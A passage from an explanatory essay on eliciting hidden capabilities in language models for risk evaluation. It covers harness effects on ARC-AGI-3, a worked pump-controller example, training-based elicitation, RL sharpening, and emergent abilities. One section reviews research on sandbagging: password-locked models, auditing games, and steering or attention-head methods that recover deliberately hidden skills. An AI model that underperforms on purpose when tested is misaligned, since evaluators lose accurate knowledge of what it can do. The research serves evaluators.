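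Other harnesses clearly supply the skill themselves. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. The hand-built harness that helped Opus 4.6 on one game but not on another falls somewhere between eliciting a skill and supplying it. An evaluator can judge where a new harness falls by trying it with a weaker model and on tasks its makers never saw. If the weaker model does just as well, the harness is probably supplying the skill. If the gain disappears on new tasks, the makers probably built in knowledge of the old ones.

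Credit is harder to assign when the model builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one with combat rules, then one that predicted the guards' patrols. The engineers supplied a place to run code, and Astra wrote the solvers. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad. That is fair when comparing the model with people, but a risk assessor would credit Astra with the skill, because anyone who uses the model can give it a place to run code.

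Since Astra's launch, a harness maker has claimed an even larger effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5, against an official 30.16%, and takes the difference as a sign of how much intelligence goes unused without a harness. The company is reporting on its own product. It presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize restricts access to the others, so the interpretation of the score depends heavily on what the harness's makers knew about those games beforehand. If the result held up on unseen games, it would mean that a model released before Astra could already do nearly everything that Astra's headline score showed.

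ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels which of its two harnesses produced each result. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by December 2026, when thezvi's blog post *AI #197* called it the latest frontier model. ARC Prize had apparently not published a score for it. Scores on the standard harness will be more informative, because scores with the adapter have almost no room left to improve.

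### A worked verdict

Suppose a model has to write programs for an obsolete pump controller, in a language that only one long manual from the 1980s describes. The harness puts the manual at the start of the conversation. The model gets all 40 programs wrong. A retired engineer solves a sample of the problems, and the grader accepts her answers, so the test is sound.

The evaluator first asks the model what each program is supposed to do, and what several correct programs would output. The model gets 38 of the 40 right, so misunderstanding can't explain its score of zero.

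She then splits the work into six steps and tests each separately, with the relevant pages of the manual. The model succeeds 90% of the time on five of them and 20% of the time on the sixth, assigning memory addresses. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 12% of the programs (0.9⁵ × 0.2), or roughly 5 of the 40, and the chance of it getting none right would be less than 1%. Assigning memory addresses is a serious weakness, but something else must be going wrong when the model does the whole task at once.

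The model solves 39 of the same problems in Python, so it can handle the logic of pumps and valves. Its difficulty is with the old language or with how the test presents it.

The evaluator adds a hint, a one-page summary of the manual's rules for memory addresses. The model now gets that step right 90% of the time. With all six steps at 90%, it should complete about 21 of the 40 programs. It completes 6, so most of the shortfall remains even though the hint fixed the weak step.

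With the same hint, she allows 20 attempts at each problem. The model solves 24 of the problems at least once, but it would solve about 38 if every attempt at every problem had the same 15% chance of success. The failures are concentrated in particular problems, most of them the long ones.

So she checks the harness. On long problems, the conversation exceeds the harness's limit, and the harness deletes the oldest text, which is the manual. She keeps the hint and lets the model look up pages of the manual at any time. With one attempt at each problem, the model now solves 22, about as many as expected from the step tests. With a simulator to run its programs in, it solves 34.

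Poor elicitation therefore explains most of the original score of zero. The harness had been deleting the manual, which the model needed on long problems. The model usually got memory addresses wrong even with the right pages in front of it, so the hint may have supplied part of that skill, but the hint was a summary that anyone with the manual could write. The simulator gave feedback but no answers, so the additional 12 problems should count only if the people who would use the model could get a simulator.

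The remaining 6 programs all have to respond to an interrupt, a signal that makes the controller stop its current task. The model fails that step on its own, with the right pages in front of it, after a detailed hint and in 20 attempts per problem. The evaluator should report this as a probable missing skill under the procedures she tried. She should also report the scores of 22 and 34 out of 40 as what the model can do, with the conditions for each.

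## What further training can bring out, and what it adds

The evaluator with the pump controller still has six programs that the model can't write. She could fine-tune the model on other programs that respond to interrupts. If it then wrote all six, she wouldn't know whether the training had taught it the skill or brought out one it already had.

She could train the model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate correct answers, so she needs someone who can produce them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so she only needs a way to recognise a correct answer, but the model has to succeed occasionally.

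Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it affects how easily other people could get the same result. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden skill, but that adding a missing one is harder. The difference also matters when evaluators fine-tune a model to find the worst it could do after release, or to predict what a later model will do. Evaluators can't tell a hidden skill from a missing one by the score before training, so researchers have looked at how much training it takes to raise that score.

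### How much a model has to learn

The simplest measure is the number of training examples. If a model improves greatly after one or two, those examples can hardly have contained the whole skill. Donoway and colleagues explain how a single example can improve a model so much. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4", "2 × 2" and "A simple addition problem". If a model can already give all three, one example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants.

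Researchers can also count how many parameters they have to change to improve a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a small random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from training all of them, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. It is hard to see how so little could hold a new skill, so the models must already have had most of what they needed.

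Donoway and colleagues propose a third measure, the amount of information that a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave that answer, so an answer with a probability of 1/32 counts as 5 bits and one with a probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit. They then compare these values with the trained model's average surprise on new questions, *L*. If ℓ₁ is the surprise at the first answer, ℓ₂ at the second, and so on, the excess description length of *n* examples is

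EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*).

Suppose two models start with a surprise of 5 bits per answer and end with 1 bit. The first reaches 1 bit after a single example, so its excess description length is 4 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 2,000 bits. The two models would score the same as each other before training and again after it, but the first probably had the skill already.

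In real models, according to *Bits That Count* (2026), a few bits from one example are often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance when it already has the skill, while teaching a skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. Each further example adds less information than the one before when training reveals an existing skill, but the gain per example can rise at first when training teaches a new one, because the model has to see many separate parts of the task before it can do the whole. If a task has 50 equally common parts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all.

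The best evidence that the measure reflects what a model already knows comes from an experiment by Donoway and colleagues. They report that when a task would normally have to be taught, first teaching the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, reduced the information it needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. The task then looked like a case of elicitation.

It is still hard to separate training that brings out a skill from training that adds one. Suppose a model can do seven of a task's eight stages and a short course of training teaches it the eighth. The amount of information is small, but the eighth stage is new. A low value is therefore best read as a sign that the model was close to having the skill. That may be all a risk assessor needs to know, since an attacker could do the remaining training with little effort, whether or not we call it teaching.

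A high value doesn't show that the skill was missing either, because excess description length depends on the training method. An inefficient method can give a high value even for a hidden skill. Part of the total may also come from learning the required answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. All three measures also need a supply of correct answers, which evaluators lack on many unfamiliar tasks.

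### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Reinforcement learning doesn't require worked answers, and companies use it heavily to make models better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new skills or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

They usually test this by measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they generate *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. The estimate is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include a correct one:

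pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. They then average over all the problems.

Pass@*k* can rise for small *k* and fall for large *k* at the same time. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four:

| Attempts (*k*) | Before training | After training |
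|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | about 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks only once. But the original model can solve every problem the trained model can, as well as some the trained model can't.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised pass@1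 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained models' solutions were new. A base model could solve nearly all the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that its trained version solved. It also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the trained version wrote for two of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions that their base models could already produce.

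Guessing can't explain much of the result, though a base model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was valid. They saw the same result in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

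*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times per problem. But it was already right in 23.5% of single samples, so these skills weren't very hard to elicit. The study attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting, and finds that longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

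The way reinforcement learning works helps explain why it struggles with problems that are out of reach. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the software gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success.

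To get past this obstacle, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original models' score, whereas with reinforcement learning alone it fell by half a point.

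This shows that training can bring problems within reach, but the new solutions came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues' result also shows that the proposed dividing lines can conflict. Their training looks like elicitation if judged by the number of worked examples, about 60 in all, but like teaching if judged by pass@256. Neither verdict is certain, because a model that fails 256 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1%.

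Longer training might also add skills without a teacher, a possibility that Yue and colleagues left open. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how. It shows that the expected push training gives a possible next word is proportional to the probability the model already assigns to that word. Early training therefore reinforces familiar good choices quickly and rare better ones barely at all, so the range of solvable problems may shrink. Once the familiar choices have little left to gain, training can make a rare better choice more common if the model happens to sample it, and the range may grow again.

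Yao and colleagues demonstrate these two stages in a toy model with a few possible actions. Their result makes it unsafe to extrapolate from short training runs to long ones, but it doesn't show how often long runs discover anything new. The experiments also used small models by current standards, mostly on problems with a single short answer. Agents that practise in software environments get feedback on their actions, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that such interaction could produce skills that the base model lacks.

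The sharpening effect matters to an evaluator even if reinforcement learning adds no new capabilities. A model that goes from solving a task once in 200 attempts to solving it nearly every time is much more dangerous if each attempt is expensive or the user can't recognise a success. Where possible, the evaluator should also give the base model many attempts at each task, because the trained model may no longer solve some tasks that the base model can.

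### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Elicitation methods are easier to judge when we know what a model can do, so some researchers have built models with known hidden skills. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced models that use certain skills only if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so an elicitation method works if it gets the model to that score without the password.

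Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the locked skill completely, and training on one skill sometimes unlocked others, even some with a different password. When the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example if a model's hidden skill exceeds what any person could demonstrate.

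Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning again worked best. Putting a few examples in the prompt and writing the beginning of the model's answer each worked fairly well. Activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it runs, was ineffective.

The UK's AI Security Institute made the test harder by having one team hide skills and another look for them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some underperformed on certain tests, and others had odd behaviours that didn't affect their scores. The second team had to tell which were which, and classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two once it could train them.

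Training was much better at restoring the hidden skills than at identifying which models had them. Training on a single correct demonstration from the sandbagged test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Training the models not to refuse requests failed, and so did training them on demonstrations from tests on which they were not sandbagging.

Training on other tests failed, which seems to conflict with the finding that unlocking one skill can unlock others. This may be because the training task in the earlier experiments was itself locked, so the model had to stop underperforming to get it right. If a model already does its best on the training task, training has no underperformance to correct. An evaluator who can't get demonstrations of a dangerous task should therefore be wary of substituting a harmless one.

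The demonstration also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, which is why the second team found it hard to distinguish them from the models that were. A large gain after one example shows that the original test underestimated the model, but not that the model was underperforming on purpose.

A sandbagging model can do the task, and would do it if the prompt didn't contain whatever makes it underperform. Its score therefore depends on something irrelevant to the task, such as a password or a sign that it is being tested. A model with an unused skill may instead fail the same way in every setting, because nothing in its training has connected the skill to that kind of request. To elicit the skill, the evaluator may have to build that connection, whereas with a sandbagging model she has to remove the cause of the underperformance.

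### Changing a model from the inside

Two studies from 2026 suggest that changing a model's internal activity can work better than *The Elicitation Game* found. Both compare the model when it is underperforming with the same model when it is doing its best.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, took the average difference between a model's internal activity when locked and when unlocked by a password. This difference gives a direction along which they can measure the model's position. One small Qwen model was at about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Moving it to zero recovered only 26% of the lost performance. Its accuracy stayed low until it was about 60% of the way to the unlocked position and then rose sharply, so a small shift toward that position would have had no visible effect.

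Le and colleagues instead set the position directly to its unlocked value at a few selected layers, without changing any parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance in eleven password-locked models. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge that a model had been withholding. Among the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered nearly all the lost performance in two Mistral models but only 44% in a Gemma model.

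Whether the method works depends on how the skill was hidden. A direction that worked for a model told to underperform didn't work for one fine-tuned to do so. Le and colleagues also couldn't restore models trained with circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity again at every step. For programming, the method worked on models specialised in code but was fragile on a general-purpose model.

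In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried switching off attention heads, the components that move information between different places in the text. They instructed four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, and looked for groups of heads whose activity became less coordinated when the model underperformed. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered some of the lost accuracy, though the amount varied between models. It recovered more than switching off random heads did on average. When the models were told to answer correctly, it lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

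These methods can avoid retraining the model, so the evaluator is less likely to be teaching it the skill. Le and colleagues give the model the same adjustment for every question, so the adjustment can't contain the answers. But to find it, they need examples of the model using the skill, or at least of how it behaves when it isn't holding back. If a model has never succeeded at a task, the evaluator doesn't know what internal activity would accompany success.

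### Skills that a model has never used

The same problem limits what we can learn about unfamiliar tasks from all the experiments with hidden skills. To be sure that a skill was hidden, researchers started with a model that had already shown it, then trained or instructed the model to stop using it. The model still had the skill, and one example or one internal adjustment could bring it back. On an unfamiliar task, the model may have the necessary component skills but never have combined them.

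Fine-tuning could plausibly bring out an unused skill that nothing is actively suppressing when the model only needs to recognise what the task is, as with GPT-4o and chess. But the letter-string models of Zhao and colleagues almost never managed a new combination of two familiar operations without some examples of it in training, because they had never formed that skill. Experiments on password-locked models, whose skills are hidden rather than missing, can't show how much training it takes to form a new one.

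The experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught a related skill beforehand is closer to what evaluators need, because it measures how much existing knowledge reduces the training needed to learn a different task. A more direct test would train two models from scratch, one on every component of a task but never on the components combined, and the other in the same way but with one component left out. If a small amount of fine-tuning then enabled the first model to do the task, and the same amount did not enable the second, evaluators would have better reason to trust that kind of fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks.

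Failure in the hidden-skill experiments is more informative than success. If a method can't recover a skill that the model was using successfully until the researchers locked it, we have little reason to trust the method with a skill the model has never used. The failures so far count against relying on prompts alone or on demonstrations from a different task.

An evaluator without demonstrations could try using the model's own judgements as training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has a model label a set of examples without any human answers. A search program looks for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels.

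This worked as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and the truth of common claims. When the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, it was right 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. Training on correct labels did no better, and a prompt with examples labelled by people didn't bring out the model's full ability, because many of those labels were wrong. So evaluators can sometimes elicit a skill that they don't have themselves.

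But the method failed on the poems about the sun, a task the researchers had designed to be impossible for it. Whether a poem mentions the sun has nothing to do with how a model judges its quality, so the concept wasn't what the researchers call "salient". The search can find labels that fit together according to a concept the model already associates with the question, but it can't discover that the evaluator had a different one in mind.

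The task was impossible by design, so we can't infer from the result how often this happens on realistic tasks. But it does show that a model can have every ability a task requires and still need outside information about what counts as success. A few labelled pairs would probably have been enough for the sun poems, and the retired engineer could write some examples of programs that respond to interrupts. Nobody could write examples of an undiscovered type of security flaw, and reinforcement learning would help only if evaluators could reliably check for a break-in and the model already sometimes found such a flaw on its own.

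## Why scores of today's models may mislead about a stronger successor

Evaluators can change the prompt, harness or training of an existing model, but to predict how a future successor will do, they have to work from the scores of today's models. If a model fails nearly every problem today, they may wrongly infer that a somewhat better one will still fail most of them.

In an example with invented numbers, a model can solve 40% of the problems in a test with the best feasible elicitation. With a plain prompt, it solves only one in eight of those, so it scores 5%. Its successor can solve 60% of the problems with the best feasible elicitation, and it solves nine in ten of those with the same plain prompt, so it scores 54%. The plain-prompt score rises about elevenfold, although the share of problems the model can solve with the best elicitation rises by only half.

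A forecaster who knew the skill would grow by half and raised the score in proportion would have predicted 7.5%. If the skill had stayed at 40% and the successor had only shown more of it, the score would have been 36%. Most of the rise therefore came from the shrinking of the elicitation gap from 35 points to 6.

The Brainfuck and cipher results are good evidence that models sometimes fail unfamiliar tasks for reasons other than a missing skill, but they don't show that successors will need less help. That claim is about how the gap changes between generations of models, and checking it requires knowing why scores have risen in the past.

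### Three reasons a score can rise

A successor may score higher because its skill has grown, because its elicitation gap has shrunk, or because its developer has added the task, or something like it, to the training data. Once the successor is out, evaluators can partly tell these apart. They try the best elicitation methods on both models, and they test both on a comparable task that is unlikely to be in either model's training. In the pure cases, they would see this:

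| What changed | Plain prompt | Best elicitation | Plain prompt, comparable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill grew | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Gap shrank | Rises | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Task entered training | Rises | May rise | Stays about the same |

Real increases are usually mixtures. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, took one apart, using 56 models without post-training. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report putting question-and-answer material into pretraining. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

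*A* = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*.

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *r* is the score from guessing, and *C* is the computation used to pretrain the model. The constant *c* is the point where models start to beat guessing, and *α* is how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

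The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which lost their lead.

That result alone doesn't show whether the older models already had the skill, since hundreds of thousands of examples can teach a model a lot. A further experiment mostly settles the question for MMLU. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves, instead of listing four options and having it pick a letter. Newer models then had no significant lead, even without fine-tuning. So they apparently knew no more than older models trained with the same amount of computation, but were better at answering multiple-choice questions. On two other tests, newer models had no lead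 until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which gave them a large one.

In this case the gap shrank because the format had entered training, so two of the causes were really one.

The results for the Pythia models are the most worrying for a forecaster. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than chance, so larger models seemed no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with computation along much the same line as those of the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models. A forecaster can normally use scores from several generations to draw a trend that already reflects past changes in the gap, but can't do this when every score is at chance.

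These models had at most 70 billion parameters, and developers had strong reason to teach them the test format. Nobody has 100,000 practice examples for a rare and dangerous task, so this way of uncovering a hidden trend is seldom available where it would matter most.

### Help that only stronger models can use

Trying new methods on an old model is informative only if the old model can use them. Some methods have helped strong models but not weak ones.

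In the classic case, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that prompting models to write out intermediate steps improved scores only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) counted a prompting method as an emergent ability if it was useless or harmful below some scale.

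An evaluator who tried the method on a small model at the time would have been right to drop it, but should not have assumed that it would never help a larger one. The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to the models of 2022, and it has since fallen because developers now train much smaller models to reason in writing.

More recent evidence comes from giving filler tokens to models that must answer without written reasoning. Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. A model does some computation at every token it reads, so filler lets it do more computation before it answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests, but warned against assuming the same of larger models.

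The warning was justified. Around the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models on questions that require several facts in a row. Filler greatly improved the scores of the most capable models, and repeating the problem several times worked about as well. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

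Brauer and colleagues then tested filler on large open models. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24% on this task, and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can use filler, since Qwen 3 480B, which is comparable in size, gained only four points on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition.

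The benefit of repeating the problem seems to depend even less on a model's strength. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, put the whole prompt in twice and tested seven models, including small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All seven improved, with significant gains in 47 of 70 pairings of a model with a test and significant losses in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Repetition probably helps because a model reads in order and can't use later text to interpret earlier text. When the prompt is repeated, the second copy of the list comes after the question.

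Details of the setup matter too. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question had no effect on reading tests. Leviathan and colleagues also tried padding the prompt with periods, which didn't help. Their models included DeepSeek V3, which later did better with dots in Brauer and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different tasks, and Leviathan and colleagues told the models that the periods were irrelevant, whereas Brauer and colleagues showed them five examples containing filler.

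A method's failure on one model is therefore weak evidence about whether it will work on the next, though greater strength doesn't guarantee that it will. This also makes old and new models harder to compare. If chain-of-thought prompting raises the successor's score but not its predecessor's, the predecessor may have lacked the skill being tested, or it may have had the skill but been unable to benefit from the prompting.

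### Scores that fall before they rise

Larger models have scored worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. In 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected eleven such tasks, using models with up to 280 billion parameters. Anyone extrapolating from those scores would have expected still larger models to do even worse.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell with size up to a point and then rose, and on the remaining one they rose throughout.

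Wei and colleagues' tentative explanation is that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One task tells the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1. A small model can neither add nor follow the instruction, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has learned to add, which makes it worse at this task. A large enough model should be able to add and also follow the instruction to treat the numbers as text.

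In an invented example with two possible answers per question, the small model guesses every time and scores 50%. The medium one follows the distractor on 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, so it scores 20%. The large one does the right task on 70%, follows the distractor on 20% and guesses on 10%, so it scores 75%. The first two scores suggest that performance declines with size, even though the medium model has learned one of the skills that the large one uses.

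PaLM's actual recovery was less impressive, because on several tasks the largest model was still near chance or no better than the smallest. Scores kept falling on four tasks, including the digit task. But a single worked example in the prompt ended the decline on all four, which suggests that the falling scores were partly a failure of elicitation.

Scores can also rise with model size and then fall. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest organisers' own paper, describes this pattern on a task about resisting instructions planted in the input. The models tested are old, and newer ones may have no trouble with the same tasks. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a decline in scores over two or three generations as a sign that the next model will be harmless.

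### Are sudden gains real?

The most alarming possibility is that the next generation of models succeeds at tasks on which today's models fail almost completely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* drew attention to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. The best-known reply is that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, assume that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with its size. If that chance is *p*, then accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is about *p*^*L*, because every token must be right, like every move in the Tower of Hanoi. If *p* rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5% over four generations, accuracy on 30-token answers rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 47%. On a test with 100 questions, the oldest model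 would very likely score zero, and its successors would seem to have acquired the skill suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. As model size increased, accuracy on long answers seemed to jump, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had identified appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partial confidence instead, the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

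Forecasters should look for partial progress and test more, whether or not every sudden jump in scores is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. But a jump can be dangerous when a smoother score shows only gradual progress. An attack program with one wrong command may do nothing at all, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that corresponds to the harm.

Several researchers also dispute that changing the scoring method removes the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth scores can improve when the model has not become better at the task. An example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, summed over the options. Lower is better. On a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, and one that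 always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU remained when they used the Brier score. Without practice, models began to beat chance at about 10²² operations of training computation, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they beat chance from about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M, and accuracy rose much more steadily with computation. The original jump came largely from models learning to handle multiple-choice questions, not from the scoring method or a sudden gain in knowledge.

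In other cases the skill itself seems to arrive suddenly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small Pythia models through training. In one task, the model sees a sequence of digits a second time and has to predict the next digit. The probability it gave the right digit stayed tiny, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Because this probability is a continuous measure, a scoring threshold can't explain the jump. At the same point in training, the model's attention heads began drawing on different earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill.

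When a model learned the task depended partly on chance. At each model size, Baherwani and colleagues compared ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) also found that chance mattered, using hundreds of small models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The chance of landing in the successful group rose gradually with size, although any single series of increasingly large models could show a jump. The two groups remained when error was measured on a continuous scale.

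It is unclear how much this kind of luck still affects frontier models, which are too expensive to train hundreds of times. If it does, a developer that trains one large model per generation sees only one of several possible outcomes. When that model lacks a skill, another training run at the same size might have produced it, and the next model may have it without any change in method that a forecaster could have noticed.

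### Why an average can rise smoothly while one task jumps

People who doubt sudden gains can also point to steady overall progress. The average error in predicting text falls predictably as models grow, and indices that combine many benchmarks tend to rise smoothly. It seems odd that a single skill would behave so differently.

Sudden jumps on individual tasks are compatible with a smoothly rising average. If 1,000 tasks each go from 0% to 100% at a different moment, each jump raises the average by only a tenth of a point. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on this by assuming that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, each of which the model either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used pieces first.

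Suppose that the *k*-th most common piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², and that every missing piece costs the same amount of error each time the model needs it. After the model has learned *n* pieces, the remaining error is proportional to

1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + … ≈ 1/*n*.

Doubling the number of pieces the model has learned halves its error, which gives a smooth curve even though the model learns each piece abruptly. Learning the 1,000th piece reduces the remaining error by only about 0.1%, but makes any task that requires that piece go from impossible to possible.

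Michaud and colleagues found only tentative signs that the pieces of real language models follow such a pattern. If the theory is roughly right, though, unfamiliar tasks depend on rarely used pieces, which a model learns late and which hardly affect the average. A smooth index would then be least informative about the tasks furthest from training.

A model's score on a task that requires several skills can also jump suddenly while each skill improves smoothly, because the skills' success rates multiply. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a demonstration of this effect.

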